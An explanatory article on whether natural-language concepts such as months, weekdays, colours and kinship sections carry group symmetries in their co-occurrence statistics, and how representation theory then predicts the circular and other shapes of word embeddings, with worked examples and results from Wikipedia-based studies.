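# Do natural-language concepts carry group actions that representation theory could use?

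## What is a group action on a set of words, and what does it predict?

Language models are computer programs that learn to continue text. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors of related words often form regular shapes. The best-known case is the calendar. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched two openly available models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for features that a single direction cannot represent. They found circles for the days of the week and for the months of the year. The months are arranged in calendar order, with December next to January.

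The models learned this from text, and one explanation is that the text has a symmetry. If how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, then moving every month forward by one leaves these statistics unchanged. In that case representation theory, the branch of algebra that studies how symmetries act on spaces of vectors, predicts a circle. Other symmetries would predict other shapes, so the explanation could extend well beyond the calendar, depending on how many concepts have a symmetry of the right kind.

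### Groups and the ways they move words

A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another gives an operation in the set, one operation does nothing, and every operation can be undone by an operation in the set. The twelve shifts of the calendar months form the cyclic group Z_12, and the shifts of the days of the week form Z_7. In Z_12, a shift of five months followed by a shift of nine amounts to a shift of two, and a shift of nine undoes a shift of three. The order of operations does not matter in a cyclic group, but it does in the dihedral group D_n, which consists of the n rotations and n reflections of a regular polygon with n sides. Rotating a polygon and then flipping it generally leaves it in a different position from flipping it first.

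A group action is a rule by which each operation in a group moves the members of some set, such that doing two operations in turn has the same effect as doing their combination. For example, Z_12 acts on the month names by shifting them around the calendar, so "shift by one" sends January to February and December to January. An action is transitive if, for any two members of the set, some operation takes one to the other. The calendar shifts are transitive, but the action of the two-element group that swaps "north" with "south" and leaves "equator" alone is not, because no operation in it takes "north" to "equator".

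An action is free if every operation except the do-nothing one moves every word. The shifts act freely on the months, but the reflections do not, because the reflection that exchanges February with December and March with November leaves January and July in place. When an action is both free and transitive, for any two words exactly one operation takes the first to the second. There are then as many words as operations, and once a starting word is chosen, each word can stand for the operation that leads to it from the start. With January as the start, April stands for "shift by three".

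A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that the group acts on a space of vectors. One representation of Z_12 rotates the plane by 30 degrees for every month of shift, another rotates it by 60 degrees, and a third acts on a single number and reverses its sign at every odd shift. Each is an irreducible representation, or irrep, which means that the space has no smaller subspace, apart from the zero vector, that every operation maps to itself. The planes qualify because a rotation by 30 or 60 degrees moves every line through the origin. Textbooks usually work with complex numbers, where every irrep of a cyclic group is one-dimensional and each of these planes splits in two, but word vectors have real coordinates, so the planes stay whole. Over the twelve months, the two coordinates in each plane follow a cosine and a sine wave that repeat a whole number of times per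 year, and these waves are the Fourier modes of the cycle.

### From word counts to word vectors

The link between groups and word vectors runs through a table of counts. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them near each other in a body of text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* has the entries

M*(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

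If the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, the entry is 0. If they appear together twice as often, it is 0.67, and three times as often gives 1. Words that never appear together get −2, and no entry can exceed 2. For moderate values, the entry is very close to the logarithm of the ratio of the observed frequency to the chance frequency. Linguists call this logarithm pointwise mutual information.

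Word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector (its embedding), learns only from such co-occurrences. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced its training objective with a simpler approximation, found that the simplified model trains and performs much like the original, and solved it exactly. The simplified model learns its directions one at a time, and its final vectors depend only on the statistics of the text and the training settings.

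In practice, training adjusts the word vectors so that their dot products come as close as possible to the entries of M*. An eigenvector of M* is a pattern, one number per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The entry of M* for two words is the sum, over all these patterns, of the eigenvalue times the two words' numbers in the pattern. By a classical theorem of linear algebra, the best fit with d numbers per word keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each pattern is its number in that pattern multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. These directions are also the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which they vary most.

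Negative eigenvalues are a complication, and they are common in real text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found roughly as many negative as positive ones in the table for English Wikipedia. Word2vec keeps two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, so it can also represent the negative patterns, with a size that depends on the absolute value of the eigenvalue. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues therefore apply their exact condition to the positive and negative parts of the table separately. They also attribute their simpler formula's errors to this complication, since the formula usually misjudges the overall scale of the shapes but gets the relative sizes right.

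### Why shifts give waves

The statistics of a set of words are invariant under a group if M* stays the same when a group operation moves both words of every pair:

M*(g·x, g·y) = M*(x, y) for every operation g and all words x and y.

For the months and Z_12, this means that the entry for January and March equals the entry for June and August, and the entry for November and January. Measured month statistics satisfy this condition only approximately. When it holds exactly, each entry depends only on the interval between the two months, through a function C called the kernel. A symmetric table for twelve words has 78 free entries, while the kernel has seven free values, one for each interval from zero to six months.

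Tables of this kind are circulant: each row repeats the row above, moved along by one place. Their eigenvectors are always waves, and the reason takes only a few lines. Number the months by x and take the wave w(x) = cos(2πkx/12), which fits k times into the year. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives, for month x, the sum over all shifts d of C(d)·w(x + d). The kernel has the same value for a shift of d and a shift of −d, so the terms pair up. Since cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, the sum equals w(x) multiplied by

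λ_k = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/12) + C(2) cos(2π·2k/12) + … + C(11) cos(2π·11k/12).

The result is the same wave, rescaled by λ_k. The same argument works for the sine, with the same λ_k, so the waves come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. Each pair spans a plane in which the months form a circle. The twelve months have five such planes, one constant pattern, and one pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. The seven weekdays have three planes and one constant pattern, but no alternating pattern because seven is odd.

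Proposition 1 of Karkada and colleagues gives the coordinates for n words spaced evenly on a cycle, with invariant statistics and enough embedding dimensions for every pattern. On the circle of wave k, successive words sit k/n of a full turn apart, and the radius is √(2λ_k/n). The alternating pattern, which has no partner, gets a single coordinate of size √(λ/n). If an eigenvalue is negative, the formula uses its absolute value. The constant pattern doesn't affect the shape because principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector.

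The group determines which patterns are available, and the kernel determines their sizes. In the month data, the kernel falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between months, which gives the slowest waves the largest radii. The wave that completes one cycle per year therefore dominates and produces a circle in two dimensions, while faster waves add smaller ripples.

M* has the same value for a pair of words whichever comes first, so statistics that are unchanged by every shift of a cycle are also unchanged by every reflection of it. The table for the months would therefore also have D_12 symmetry, and we could not use it to tell a calendar that runs forwards from one that runs backwards.

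### Four seasons by hand

With only four seasons, the whole calculation can be done on paper, here with invented similarities. Let the entry of M* be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. This means that a season appears near another mention of itself three times as often as expected by chance, near each neighbour one and a half times as often, and near its opposite about 1.1 times as often.

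The row for spring, in the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, is (1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), and each later row moves it along by one place. The waves on a cycle of four are simple enough to write out:

| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Once round, cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Once round, sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
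| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the row for spring by the cosine pattern gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The row for summer gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, as it should. For the alternating pattern, the row for spring gives 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

Subtracting the average removes the constant pattern, and the other three patterns give each season three coordinates. The cosine and sine give a radius of √(2 × 0.9/4) = 0.67, and the alternating pattern gives a height of ±√(0.3/4) = ±0.27. Spring therefore sits at (0.67, 0, 0.27), summer at (0, 0.67, −0.27), autumn at (−0.67, 0, 0.27) and winter at (0, −0.67, −0.27). Seen from above, the words form a square in the order of the year. Spring and autumn sit slightly higher than summer and winter, which makes a four-point version of the saddle, often compared to a Pringles crisp, that appears in three-dimensional plots of the months.

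Whether a circle is the most visible feature depends on the numbers in the kernel as well as its symmetry. If we swap the two similarities, so that opposite seasons score 0.4 and neighbours 0.1, the group is the same and the statistics are still invariant, but the eigenvalues become 1.6, 0.6 (twice) and 1.2. The leading non-constant direction is now the alternating one, which puts spring and autumn on one side and summer and winter on the other.

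### Any finite group

The argument doesn't require the group to be a cycle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves the corresponding result for every finite group that acts freely and transitively on a set of words. Each word then corresponds to an operation, and the invariant table again reduces to a kernel C. The entry for the words g and h is C(g⁻¹h), the value of C at the operation that gives h when followed by g. Moving both words by the same operation doesn't change g⁻¹h, so the entry stays the same.

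Their Theorem 4.1 states that the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the matrices of the group's irreps. The proof follows the one for waves. An irrep ρ assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each operation g. Adding up these matrices over the whole group, with the kernel as weights, gives a single small matrix Ĉ(ρ), which has the same role as λ_k did for the months. Let u be an eigenvector of Ĉ(ρ) with eigenvalue λ. Taking a fixed entry of the vector ρ(g)u for each word g defines a pattern over the words. Multiplying M* by this pattern gives the same entry of the sum over k of C(k)ρ(g)ρ(k)u. This sum equals ρ(g)Ĉ(ρ)u, so the result is λ times the original pattern. The factor ρ(g) can be pulled out of the sum because a representation respects the way operations combine, so that ρ(gk) = ρ(g)ρ(k). Patterns built this way account for the whole table because the squares of the dimensions of a group's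 irreps add up to the number of its operations.

The theorem recovers the circles for Z_12 and gives something new for groups in which the order of operations matters. One such group is D_12, which has 24 operations, four irreps of dimension one and five of dimension two (4 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 24). Storan and colleagues let it act on the 24 major and minor chords. They also have a second theorem, for words that correspond to points on a sphere, such as the names of stars.

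The theorem also predicts ties among the eigenvalues, because an irrep of dimension d produces eigenvalues that each occur at least d times. In measured data the ties are only approximate, and near-ties at the expected places are a first sign of a group action. The predicted shape, by contrast, follows from invariance by algebra alone. Storan and colleagues compute their word embeddings directly from the table instead of training a model, so a close match between those embeddings and the theory only reflects how invariant the table is. Large language models, which the theorems do not cover, provide a more independent check.

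### An action by itself predicts nothing

It is easy to find a group that acts on a given set of words. Any twelve words, say "invoice", "otter", "velvet" and nine others, can be arranged in a circle, and Z_12 then acts on them by rotation, freely and transitively. The twelve words have 479,001,600 permutations, and any group of these permutations also acts on them. An action predicts something about the word vectors only if the words' statistics are invariant under it. Storan and colleagues describe this invariance as a strong property that many word families will not have.

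No measured table is exactly invariant, so Storan and colleagues measure how close a table comes to invariance. They put two entries of M* in the same class if some group operation carries one to the other, then replace every entry with the average of its class. The invariance R squared is the share of the table's variation that remains after this averaging. It is 1 when the table is exactly invariant and 0 when every class has the same average.

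In the invented table for the seasons, we can raise spring with summer to 0.6 and lower winter with spring to 0.2, as if writers often mentioned the warm seasons together. The average for neighbours is still 0.4, and the invariance R squared is 0.91. Most of that score comes from the diagonal, where each season is paired with itself. The R squared over pairs of different seasons alone is 0.60. A high value can therefore hide a lot of irregularity among the pairs of different words, which are the ones that reflect the words' order.

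On this measure, a smaller group always scores at least as well as any larger group that contains it, because it requires fewer entries to be equal. The group that contains only the do-nothing operation scores a perfect 1 on any table. A score therefore means little without the size of the group and the scores of its rivals. A high score can also arise by luck. In their study of chords, Storan and colleagues guard against this by shuffling the labels at random many times and counting how often a shuffled order does as well as the real one. This safeguard works better for larger families. Four seasons can be arranged in a cycle in only three ways that differ in their classes of pairs, so a chance match is quite likely, whereas twelve months can be arranged in almost ten million. Even then, the calendar gets the same score as a cycle that advances five months at a time (January, June, November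 and so on), because both sort the pairs into the same classes. The kernel shows which of these cycles is the prominent one.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use "group action" in another sense in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, where the group consists of coordinate changes, such as stretches, turns and translations of the space in which the vectors lie. They argue that a claim about a model's representations should state which of these changes would leave it true. For example, stretching the space can change lengths and angles, so the claim that the months lie on a circle rather than an ellipse assumes a particular way of measuring distance. This group acts on the coordinates, not on the words as Z_12 does.

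### Where a symmetry can lie

The same cycle can appear in the things that words name, in the text, in the geometry of a model's vectors, and in the model's calculations. These are separate facts that each need their own evidence.

The months repeat every twelve steps regardless of what anyone writes, but whether people mention June with July as often as December with January, relative to chance, depends on writers. In the symmetry paper, Karkada and colleagues expect that no position on a scale such as the year should stand out, and that the text should be equally even, as long as no other strongly distinguishing features intervene. The expectation depends heavily on that condition, and months do differ in their holidays, weather and school terms, while "May" is also a common verb.

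The theorems lead from the text to the geometry, and only in that direction. A circle in a plot of the months does not prove that their statistics are invariant. The plot displays two dimensions, and twelve points can spread over eleven, so irregularities may lie in the nine that the plot leaves out. The theorems also concern simple word embeddings. That the same shapes turn up inside larger models is an observation, which Karkada and colleagues made by comparing their predicted curves with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. (An activation is the vector that a model computes for a word in its context at a given stage of processing.)

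A model may also arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use their circles to add days and months, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work in which a model does not. The paper's own experiments concern the ring of weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and colleagues moved the activation for a weekday around the ring in equal steps early in processing and recorded how the model's later output changed. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and jumped between them. The positions between days did not represent the time of day, with late Monday partway to Tuesday, since 99.8% of the variation between the average vectors for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Seven separate states fit Z_7, which only maps the seven days to one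 another, rather than the continuous group of all rotations that a smooth circle would suggest.

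## How much of the vocabulary could be symmetric at all?

Most sets of related words have a member that stands out, which is enough to rule out a transitive symmetry. Suppose a set has invariant statistics and an operation g carries the word x to the word y. The entry of M* for x and any word z then equals the entry for y and g·z, so the rows for x and y contain the same numbers, possibly in a different order. A transitive group has such an operation for every pair of words, so all the rows contain the same numbers. Every word must then have the same association with itself, the same strongest association with another member, and the same average association with the set.

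The words "animal", "dog", "cat", "horse" and "otter" are unlikely to be symmetric. "Animal" can appear near any of the others, and even without it, "dog" and "cat" are paired in a way that "otter" is not. Other sets have a highest member, such as "general" among army ranks, a default, such as "lion", which can include lionesses, or a typical example, such as "robin", which for many people is a typical bird. A group that is not transitive can leave the odd member in place and move the rest, but the theorem for finite groups then applies at most to the words that move.

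Symmetry is also unlikely to arise by chance. For the twelve months, invariance under Z_12 requires 71 separate equalities among the entries of M*. If we draw a line between two words whenever their entry in M* exceeds some threshold, any operation that leaves M* unchanged also leaves the resulting network unchanged. Erdős and Rényi proved in 1963 that the share of networks with any symmetry, apart from the do-nothing operation, falls to zero as the number of points grows. Real word sets are not random networks, so the theorem does not settle the matter, but it does imply that a symmetry needs a cause, and the obvious candidate is the meaning of the words.

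### Relations between words that can be undone

Linguists describe vocabulary with a short list of relations, such as "is a kind of" and "is the opposite of". A relation can serve as an operation in a group only if it takes each word in the set to exactly one word in the set, and no two words to the same one, because group operations must be reversible.

| Relation | Example | Can the step be undone across the set? | Group it supplies |
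|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of (hyponymy) | dog → animal | No, many words lead to one | None |
| Part of (meronymy) | finger → hand | No, many words lead to one | None |
| Opposite | long ↔ short | Usually, by repeating it | Two elements |
| Next on a scale | hill → mountain | No, the scale has a top | None |
| Next in a cycle | red → orange | Yes | Z_n |

The relations that fail cover most of the vocabulary. Princeton's WordNet database sorts English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms, and the most common link between these sets is "kind of". None of its link types means "comes next in a cycle". A tree of kinds can still have another sort of symmetry. Nava and Wyart (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that, in an idealised tree, the two branches below a node can change places without altering the statistics. These swaps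 never move a word up or down the tree, so their action on the vocabulary is not transitive.

Parts are more interesting, because many wholes divide into identical parts that are fully interchangeable. However, languages seldom give identical parts separate names. Cruse (1986), in *Lexical Semantics*, observes that there is little reason to name each of the hundred centimetres in a metre, and wonders why the days of the week and the months have names when the metres in a kilometre do not. He suggests that days and months may differ in function, with different activities and observances in the cultures that name them. If he is right, the differences that lead people to name otherwise interchangeable things also lead them to write about those things unevenly.

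Opposites supply the smallest nontrivial group, which consists of a swap and the identity. With a single pair of words, invariance requires only that each word is as strongly associated with itself as the other is with itself. The predicted shape is two points on a line, which any two distinct points would match. The swap becomes informative only when it exchanges the members of many pairs at once, as with "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen". According to Cruse, most speakers give "obey" as the opposite of "command" but "disobey" as the opposite of "obey", so taking the opposite twice does not lead back to "command". Opposites also differ in how people use them. Cruse notes that "very alive" and "more alive than before" sound normal, while "very dead" and "deader than before" sound odd.

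John Lyons's *Semantics* (1977) divides ordered sets into ranks, whose members do not admit degrees, and scales, whose members do. Nobody is "nearly a colonel" in the way that water can be "fairly warm". Cruse divides the sets further by whether the underlying property varies in jumps or continuously. For symmetry, it matters more that all of these sets have a first and a last member, so "one step up" is undefined for "general" or "scorching". Reversing the order can be undone, but it swaps "mound" with "mountain" and only adds another two-element group. The steps can also be unequal, since a minute is sixty seconds but a day is twenty-four hours.

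This leaves the cycles. Cruse thinks the colour terms, from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red, may be the only truly cyclic set in the language. He describes the days of the week as a helix because two relations organise them. "Stands immediately between" arranges them in a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. "Comes later in the week" arranges them in a line from Sunday to Saturday, and the Sunday that follows Saturday is a different day from the one at the start. He treats the months, seasons, parts of the day and twelve-year cycle of Chinese year names the same way. The distinction matters for M*, which records how close words are in a text but not which dates they refer to. If writers pass from Saturday to Sunday as readily as from Tuesday to Wednesday, the table for the days will be nearly circular, and if they treat the week as a unit with ends,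 it will have a break.

Even if we count every helix as a circle, the total is small. The seven weekdays, twelve months, four seasons, six hues, eight compass points, twelve notes of the scale, twelve signs of the zodiac and twelve animals of the Chinese years come to 73 words. The 24 major and minor chords, on which a larger group acts, bring this to 97. This list surely omits some cycles, but it would have to grow a thousandfold to come near the number of synonym sets in WordNet. The names of stars, whose positions lie on a sphere, would add more words than these, but few people use most of them.

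### Which domains form rings

Kinds and cycles are categories that linguists chose, and a method that starts from data might find regular shapes elsewhere. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, built a program that receives a table of features, similarities or relations and selects both the kind of structure that suits it and the best structure of that kind. The available forms included partitions into separate groups, chains, orders, rings, trees, hierarchies, grids and cylinders. For each form, a simple rule generates graphs by repeatedly splitting a node in two. The program then looks for the structure S and form F with the highest probability given the data D, using

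P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) · P(S | F) · P(F).

The first factor is higher for graphs that fit the data better, the second is higher for simpler graphs of the given form, and the third is the prior probability of the form.

Animal species gave a tree, and US Supreme Court judges, compared by their votes, gave a chain. Friendships among prisoners gave separate cliques, dominance in a troop of monkeys gave an order, and images of faces that differed in two respects gave a grid. Colours gave a ring, as did trade between islands in the Kula exchange of the western Pacific. The world's cities gave a cylinder, a ring of longitudes combined with a chain of latitudes. Each form has its own symmetries. A chain can be reversed, equal cliques can change places, and a tree allows swaps of matching branches. An order in which everyone ranks above or below everyone else allows no rearrangement. Of these forms,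 only the ring and the cylinder have a cycle of shifts, and the cylinder's shifts never move a city north or south.

Kemp and Tenenbaum picked these domains to show a variety of forms, so the proportion of rings does not estimate their frequency in the vocabulary. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum later objected that the method makes a strong assumption by considering only a fixed list of forms, so a domain with some other structure still receives the nearest form on the list. A ring is also a weaker finding than a group symmetry, because it fixes which items are adjacent but allows the distances between them to differ. The colours could form a ring with red and orange close together and green and blue far apart, but invariance under shifts would require equal steps.

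### Prominent members

Psychological experiments suggest that people do not treat the members of a category evenly, even when the category has a regular shape. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked 69 students to choose between a statement such as "North Korea is similar to Red China" and its reverse. For all 21 pairs of countries, most chose the version that puts the more prominent country second, and for this pair 66 of the 69 did. Two other groups of 77 people each rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in each pair reversed for the second group. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

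Tversky's explanation treats each item as a set of features, A for item a and B for item b. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A without B) − β·f(B without A),

where f measures how salient a collection of features is and θ, α and β are weights. Subtracting S(b, a) from S(a, b) leaves (α − β)·(f(B) − f(A)), if the salience of separate features adds up. There are therefore two ways to get symmetric judgements: the task has no direction, so that α equals β, or the two items are equally salient. A transitive symmetry that preserved salience would make all members equally salient, and the asymmetry would vanish. Where the asymmetry persists, the members are not on an equal footing.

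This "symmetry" is different from invariance under a group. M* ignores the order of a pair, so an asymmetric judgement cannot appear in it directly, but the difference in prominence that causes the asymmetry can appear as unequal rows. Tversky gives a similar example from word association, in which "leopard" prompts "tiger" more often than "tiger" prompts "leopard". He acknowledges that part of the reason may be that "tiger" is the more common word.

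Eleanor Rosch's experiments, which Tversky reinterprets, are harder to reconcile with symmetry in the cyclic cases. Hues form a circle, and so do the orientations of a line, which returns to where it started after half a turn. Yet Rosch found that people use certain colours, such as a pure red, as reference points for others, and treat vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines as reference points for lines at other angles. How much this matters depends on the size of the effect, which can be modest. In one experiment, 32 people saw pairs of letters flashed on a screen. They mistook different letters for the same one 17.1% of the time when the standard letter contained the other, and 12.4% of the time in the reverse case. Tversky regarded symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, though not as a universal principle.

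### An exact case: marriage sections

Some human conventions do put every member of a set on an equal footing. Several Aboriginal societies in Australia divide people into sections that determine whom they may marry and which section their children join. The Kariera of Western Australia have four, with these rules:

| A man of section | marries a woman of section | and their children belong to |
|---|---|---|
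| Banaka | Burung | Palyeri |
| Burung | Banaka | Karimera |
| Karimera | Palyeri | Burung |
| Palyeri | Karimera | Banaka |

The table defines three operations on the sections. "Spouse" exchanges Banaka with Burung and Karimera with Palyeri. "Father's child" exchanges Banaka with Palyeri and Burung with Karimera. "Mother's child" exchanges Banaka with Karimera and Burung with Palyeri. Each operation undoes itself, so a man's son's children are in his own section. Doing any two of them in turn, in either order, gives the third. For example, a Banaka woman has a Burung husband, and a Burung man's children are Karimera, the same result as applying "mother's child" to Banaka. Together with the do-nothing operation, the three form the four-element group Z_2 × Z_2, which is also the symmetry group of a rectangle. Exactly one of the four operations leads from any given section to any other or to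 itself, so the action is free and transitive.

The mathematician André Weil analysed such systems in an appendix to Claude Lévi-Strauss's *The Elementary Structures of Kinship* (1949), using types of marriage instead of sections. One permutation takes the parents' type of marriage to that of their sons, and another takes it to that of their daughters. A man may marry his mother's brother's daughter exactly when the two permutations give the same result in either order, which means that the group they generate is commutative.

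If text about the four names were invariant, representation theory would predict how the names are arranged. The group has four irreps, all one-dimensional, in which every operation multiplies by 1 or −1. One is constant, and each of the others splits the sections into two pairs. Separating Banaka and Palyeri from the rest follows descent through the father, separating Banaka and Karimera follows descent through the mother, and separating Banaka and Burung divides alternate generations. With invented entries in M* of 1 for a section with itself, 0.5 for spouses, 0.3 for father and child and 0.1 for mother and child, the eigenvalues for these three splits are 0.7, 0.3 and 1.1, in that order. The names would then sit at four alternate corners of a box whose longest side separates the generations.

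The symmetry in the kinship rules is exact, but it would be hard to confirm in text. The section names are rare in general English, and four words are too few for the usual check. The group sorts the six pairs of different sections into three classes, each of which divides the four sections into two pairs. Only three such divisions exist, so shuffling the names never changes the invariance R squared. Any other four words would have the same classes, so a good score could not show that kinship was the reason for it.

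### Why text is less regular than what it describes

Rock, paper, scissors has an exact symmetry as well. Each throw beats one of the others and loses to the other, and Z_3 cycles the three throws. Invariance would require the three pairs of words to have equal entries in M*, and the three words to have equal associations with themselves, which would put the words at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Ordinary text is very unlikely to satisfy this, for reasons unrelated to the game.

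Unequal word frequency is one source of asymmetry. "Paper" is far more common than "scissors". The formula for M* divides out the direct effect of frequency, but rare words still have noisier counts. If chance predicts four joint appearances, a typical variation of two in either direction gives entries from −0.67 to 0.40. If it predicts 400, the typical variation is 20 and the entries range from −0.05 to 0.05. Corrections for small counts also introduce unevenness. Storan and colleagues add a half to every joint count for chords, a quarter for stars and nothing for months. With a half added, two words that never appear together get an entry of −0.67 if chance predicts one joint appearance, but −1.96 if it predicts fifty.

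Words with several senses, such as "rock" (a stone or a kind of music), are a separate problem. Suppose only a fraction q of a word's mentions have the intended sense, and the others are unrelated to the rest of the set. A pair that would appear together R times as often as chance then appears qR + (1 − q) times as often. With q at one half, a ratio of 3 falls to 2 and the entry in M* falls from 1 to 0.67. All of the word's entries with other members shrink towards zero, so its row no longer matches theirs, as happens with "May" among the months. Nava and Wyart remove some of this interference by testing only words that have a single sense among their candidates, but the result then holds for a selected part of the vocabulary.

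The last source of irregularity is how writers distribute their attention. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" almost always come in that order, so "rock" and "scissors" are further apart than either is from "paper". This hardly matters in a three-word phrase, but it matters more for longer cycles. For the months, Storan and colleagues count pairs of words up to 16 words apart and give each pair a weight of 17 minus the distance. If a writer lists the twelve months once, with nothing in between, each pair of adjacent words gets a weight of 16. The first and last months, which are also neighbours on the cycle, are eleven words apart and get a weight of 6. Lists therefore make the statistics of a cycle more like those of a chain, unless enough other sentences put the first and last members close together. Writers also favour particular members, for the reasons of function and prominence that Cruse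 and Tversky describe. Dividing by word frequency does not remove the effect of uneven attention, because writers can favour particular pairs as well.

Storan and colleagues concede much of this. They chose months, chords and celestial objects because the statistics of these words are demonstrably close to invariant, and they say that for most of language such a structure may not be immediately clear. The three families are good evidence that the predicted shapes appear when invariance holds, but because they were selected for invariance, they don't show how often it holds. The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of words. In a general corpus of 17 million words, Storan and colleagues found no relation between how often the names of celestial objects appear together and how close the objects are in the sky, because the names mostly referred to other things.

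## Are the weekdays and the months symmetric in text?

The twelve months are the best-documented case of symmetry in word statistics. Karkada and colleagues measured it in almost all of English Wikipedia, and Storan and colleagues in a sample about 160 times smaller. No published study appears to report the same measurement for the seven weekdays, so the case for their symmetry rests on indirect evidence.

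### The months in 17 million words

The smaller test used text8, the first 100 million bytes of a cleaned copy of Wikipedia, or 17,005,207 words. The text is in lower case without punctuation, and its numbers are spelled out digit by digit. Each month appears between 2,771 and 3,650 times, excluding most uses of "may" as a verb. The twelve names form 66 pairs of different months, and exact symmetry would allow only six values among them. Storan and colleagues found that the averages at each interval predict the individual entries with an R squared of 0.87. They do not say whether this figure includes the twelve entries that pair a month with itself. If it does, the score over the other 66 pairs is probably lower, as it was in the example of the four seasons.

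Some of the remaining 13% must be sampling noise. In a text of this length, two words with 3,200 mentions each would fall within 16 words of each other about 19 times by chance. Months tend to appear near each other, so the real counts are higher, but a count of 50 still varies by about 14% by chance, and a count of 100 by about 10%.

Storan and colleagues then derived word vectors from the same table and compared them with the theory.

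| Quantity | Exact symmetry | Measured in text8 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the once-a-year wave | equal | 2.17 and 1.59 |
| Eigenvalues of the twice-a-year wave | equal | 0.88 and 0.76 |
| Purity of the once-a-year patterns | 1 | 0.99 and 0.86 |
| Purity of the twice-a-year patterns | 1 | 0.92 and 0.88 |
| Median step per month, first circle | 30° | 31° |
| Median step per month, second circle | 60° | 66° |
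| Mean cosine between predicted and measured positions | 1 | 0.96 |

Some eigenvalues are nearly equal, as expected, but they differ enough that the first circle is an ellipse, about 17% longer in one direction than in the other. The second circle is stretched by about 8%. A measured pattern's purity is the share of its squared length that belongs to a single wave, and a random pattern would score about 0.17. One of the two once-a-year patterns has a purity of 0.86, so other waves make up 14% of its squared length.

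The cosine in the last row compares each month's predicted position with its measured position in the first four dimensions, where 1 means that they lie in the same direction. Storan and colleagues first turned or flipped each predicted plane to fit the data as well as possible, so even a wrong order of months shows some agreement. Over 500 random shuffles of the labels, the mean cosine was 0.35 and 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.53, so the calendar order fits much better than a random one. However, the cosine ignores how far a month lies from the centre, and the comparison covers only four of the eleven available dimensions. The other seven belong to weaker waves, which noise and real irregularities affect more.

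### The months in 2.7 billion words

Karkada and colleagues took the November 2023 edition of English Wikipedia and dropped every article shorter than 200 words. This left 3.37 million articles, and keeping only their 25,000 most frequent words gave a text of 2.72 billion words. Noise matters much less at this size, because the pair of months that would co-occur 19 times by chance in text8 would co-occur about 3,000 times here.

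Karkada and colleagues fitted an exponential curve that wraps around the year, rather than taking six separate averages. If "January" and "April" appear together, the writer may mean the January three months before that April or the one nine months after it, so both intervals contribute to the total. A plot of the fit, with bars for the spread among pairs at the same interval, shows close agreement except on the diagonal, where a month is paired with itself. They argue that this exception is harmless, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the waves in the same order. It does change the relative sizes of the circles, though, because each radius depends on the square root of the whole eigenvalue.

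The exponential curve also constrains the shape. For a cycle with many words, it gives the circle of wave n a radius proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πσn)²),

where σ sets how slowly the association fades and the whole year has length 2. If the association fades very slowly, the second circle is half as large as the first, and if it fades very quickly, the two are almost equal. The eigenvalues from text8 put the ratio at about 0.66. That is consistent with the formula, but a range from one half to one is not hard to hit.

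Karkada and colleagues also tested individual dates by joining phrases such as "January 1" into single words, which gave 365 points on the yearly cycle instead of twelve. When they plotted one principal component of the resulting embeddings against another, the dates traced the Lissajous curves that the theory predicts, which are the loops formed by plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other. This is a stricter test than using the months, because almost any smooth loop through twelve points will look convincing, while 365 points could depart from the predicted curve in many more ways.

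Karkada and colleagues plot these fits but do not give a single invariance score for the months, so there is no number to compare with the 0.87 from text8. Such a score would be useful because any irregularity that remained in a text of 2.7 billion words would be very unlikely to be noise.

### A different way of counting

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same cycle with a different statistic. They divided WikiText, another collection of Wikipedia articles, into passages of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only whether each of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage, with one column per word. They calculated the ordinary correlation between the columns for the twelve months. January correlates more strongly with February and December than with August, and the first two principal components of these columns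 put the months in a circle.

A list of the months pulls the counts in a 16-word window towards a chain, but in a passage of 20 paragraphs it only marks all twelve months as present and gives no information about their order. The circle that Prieto and colleagues found must therefore come largely from passages that mention some months and not others, such as an account of a football season or a military campaign.

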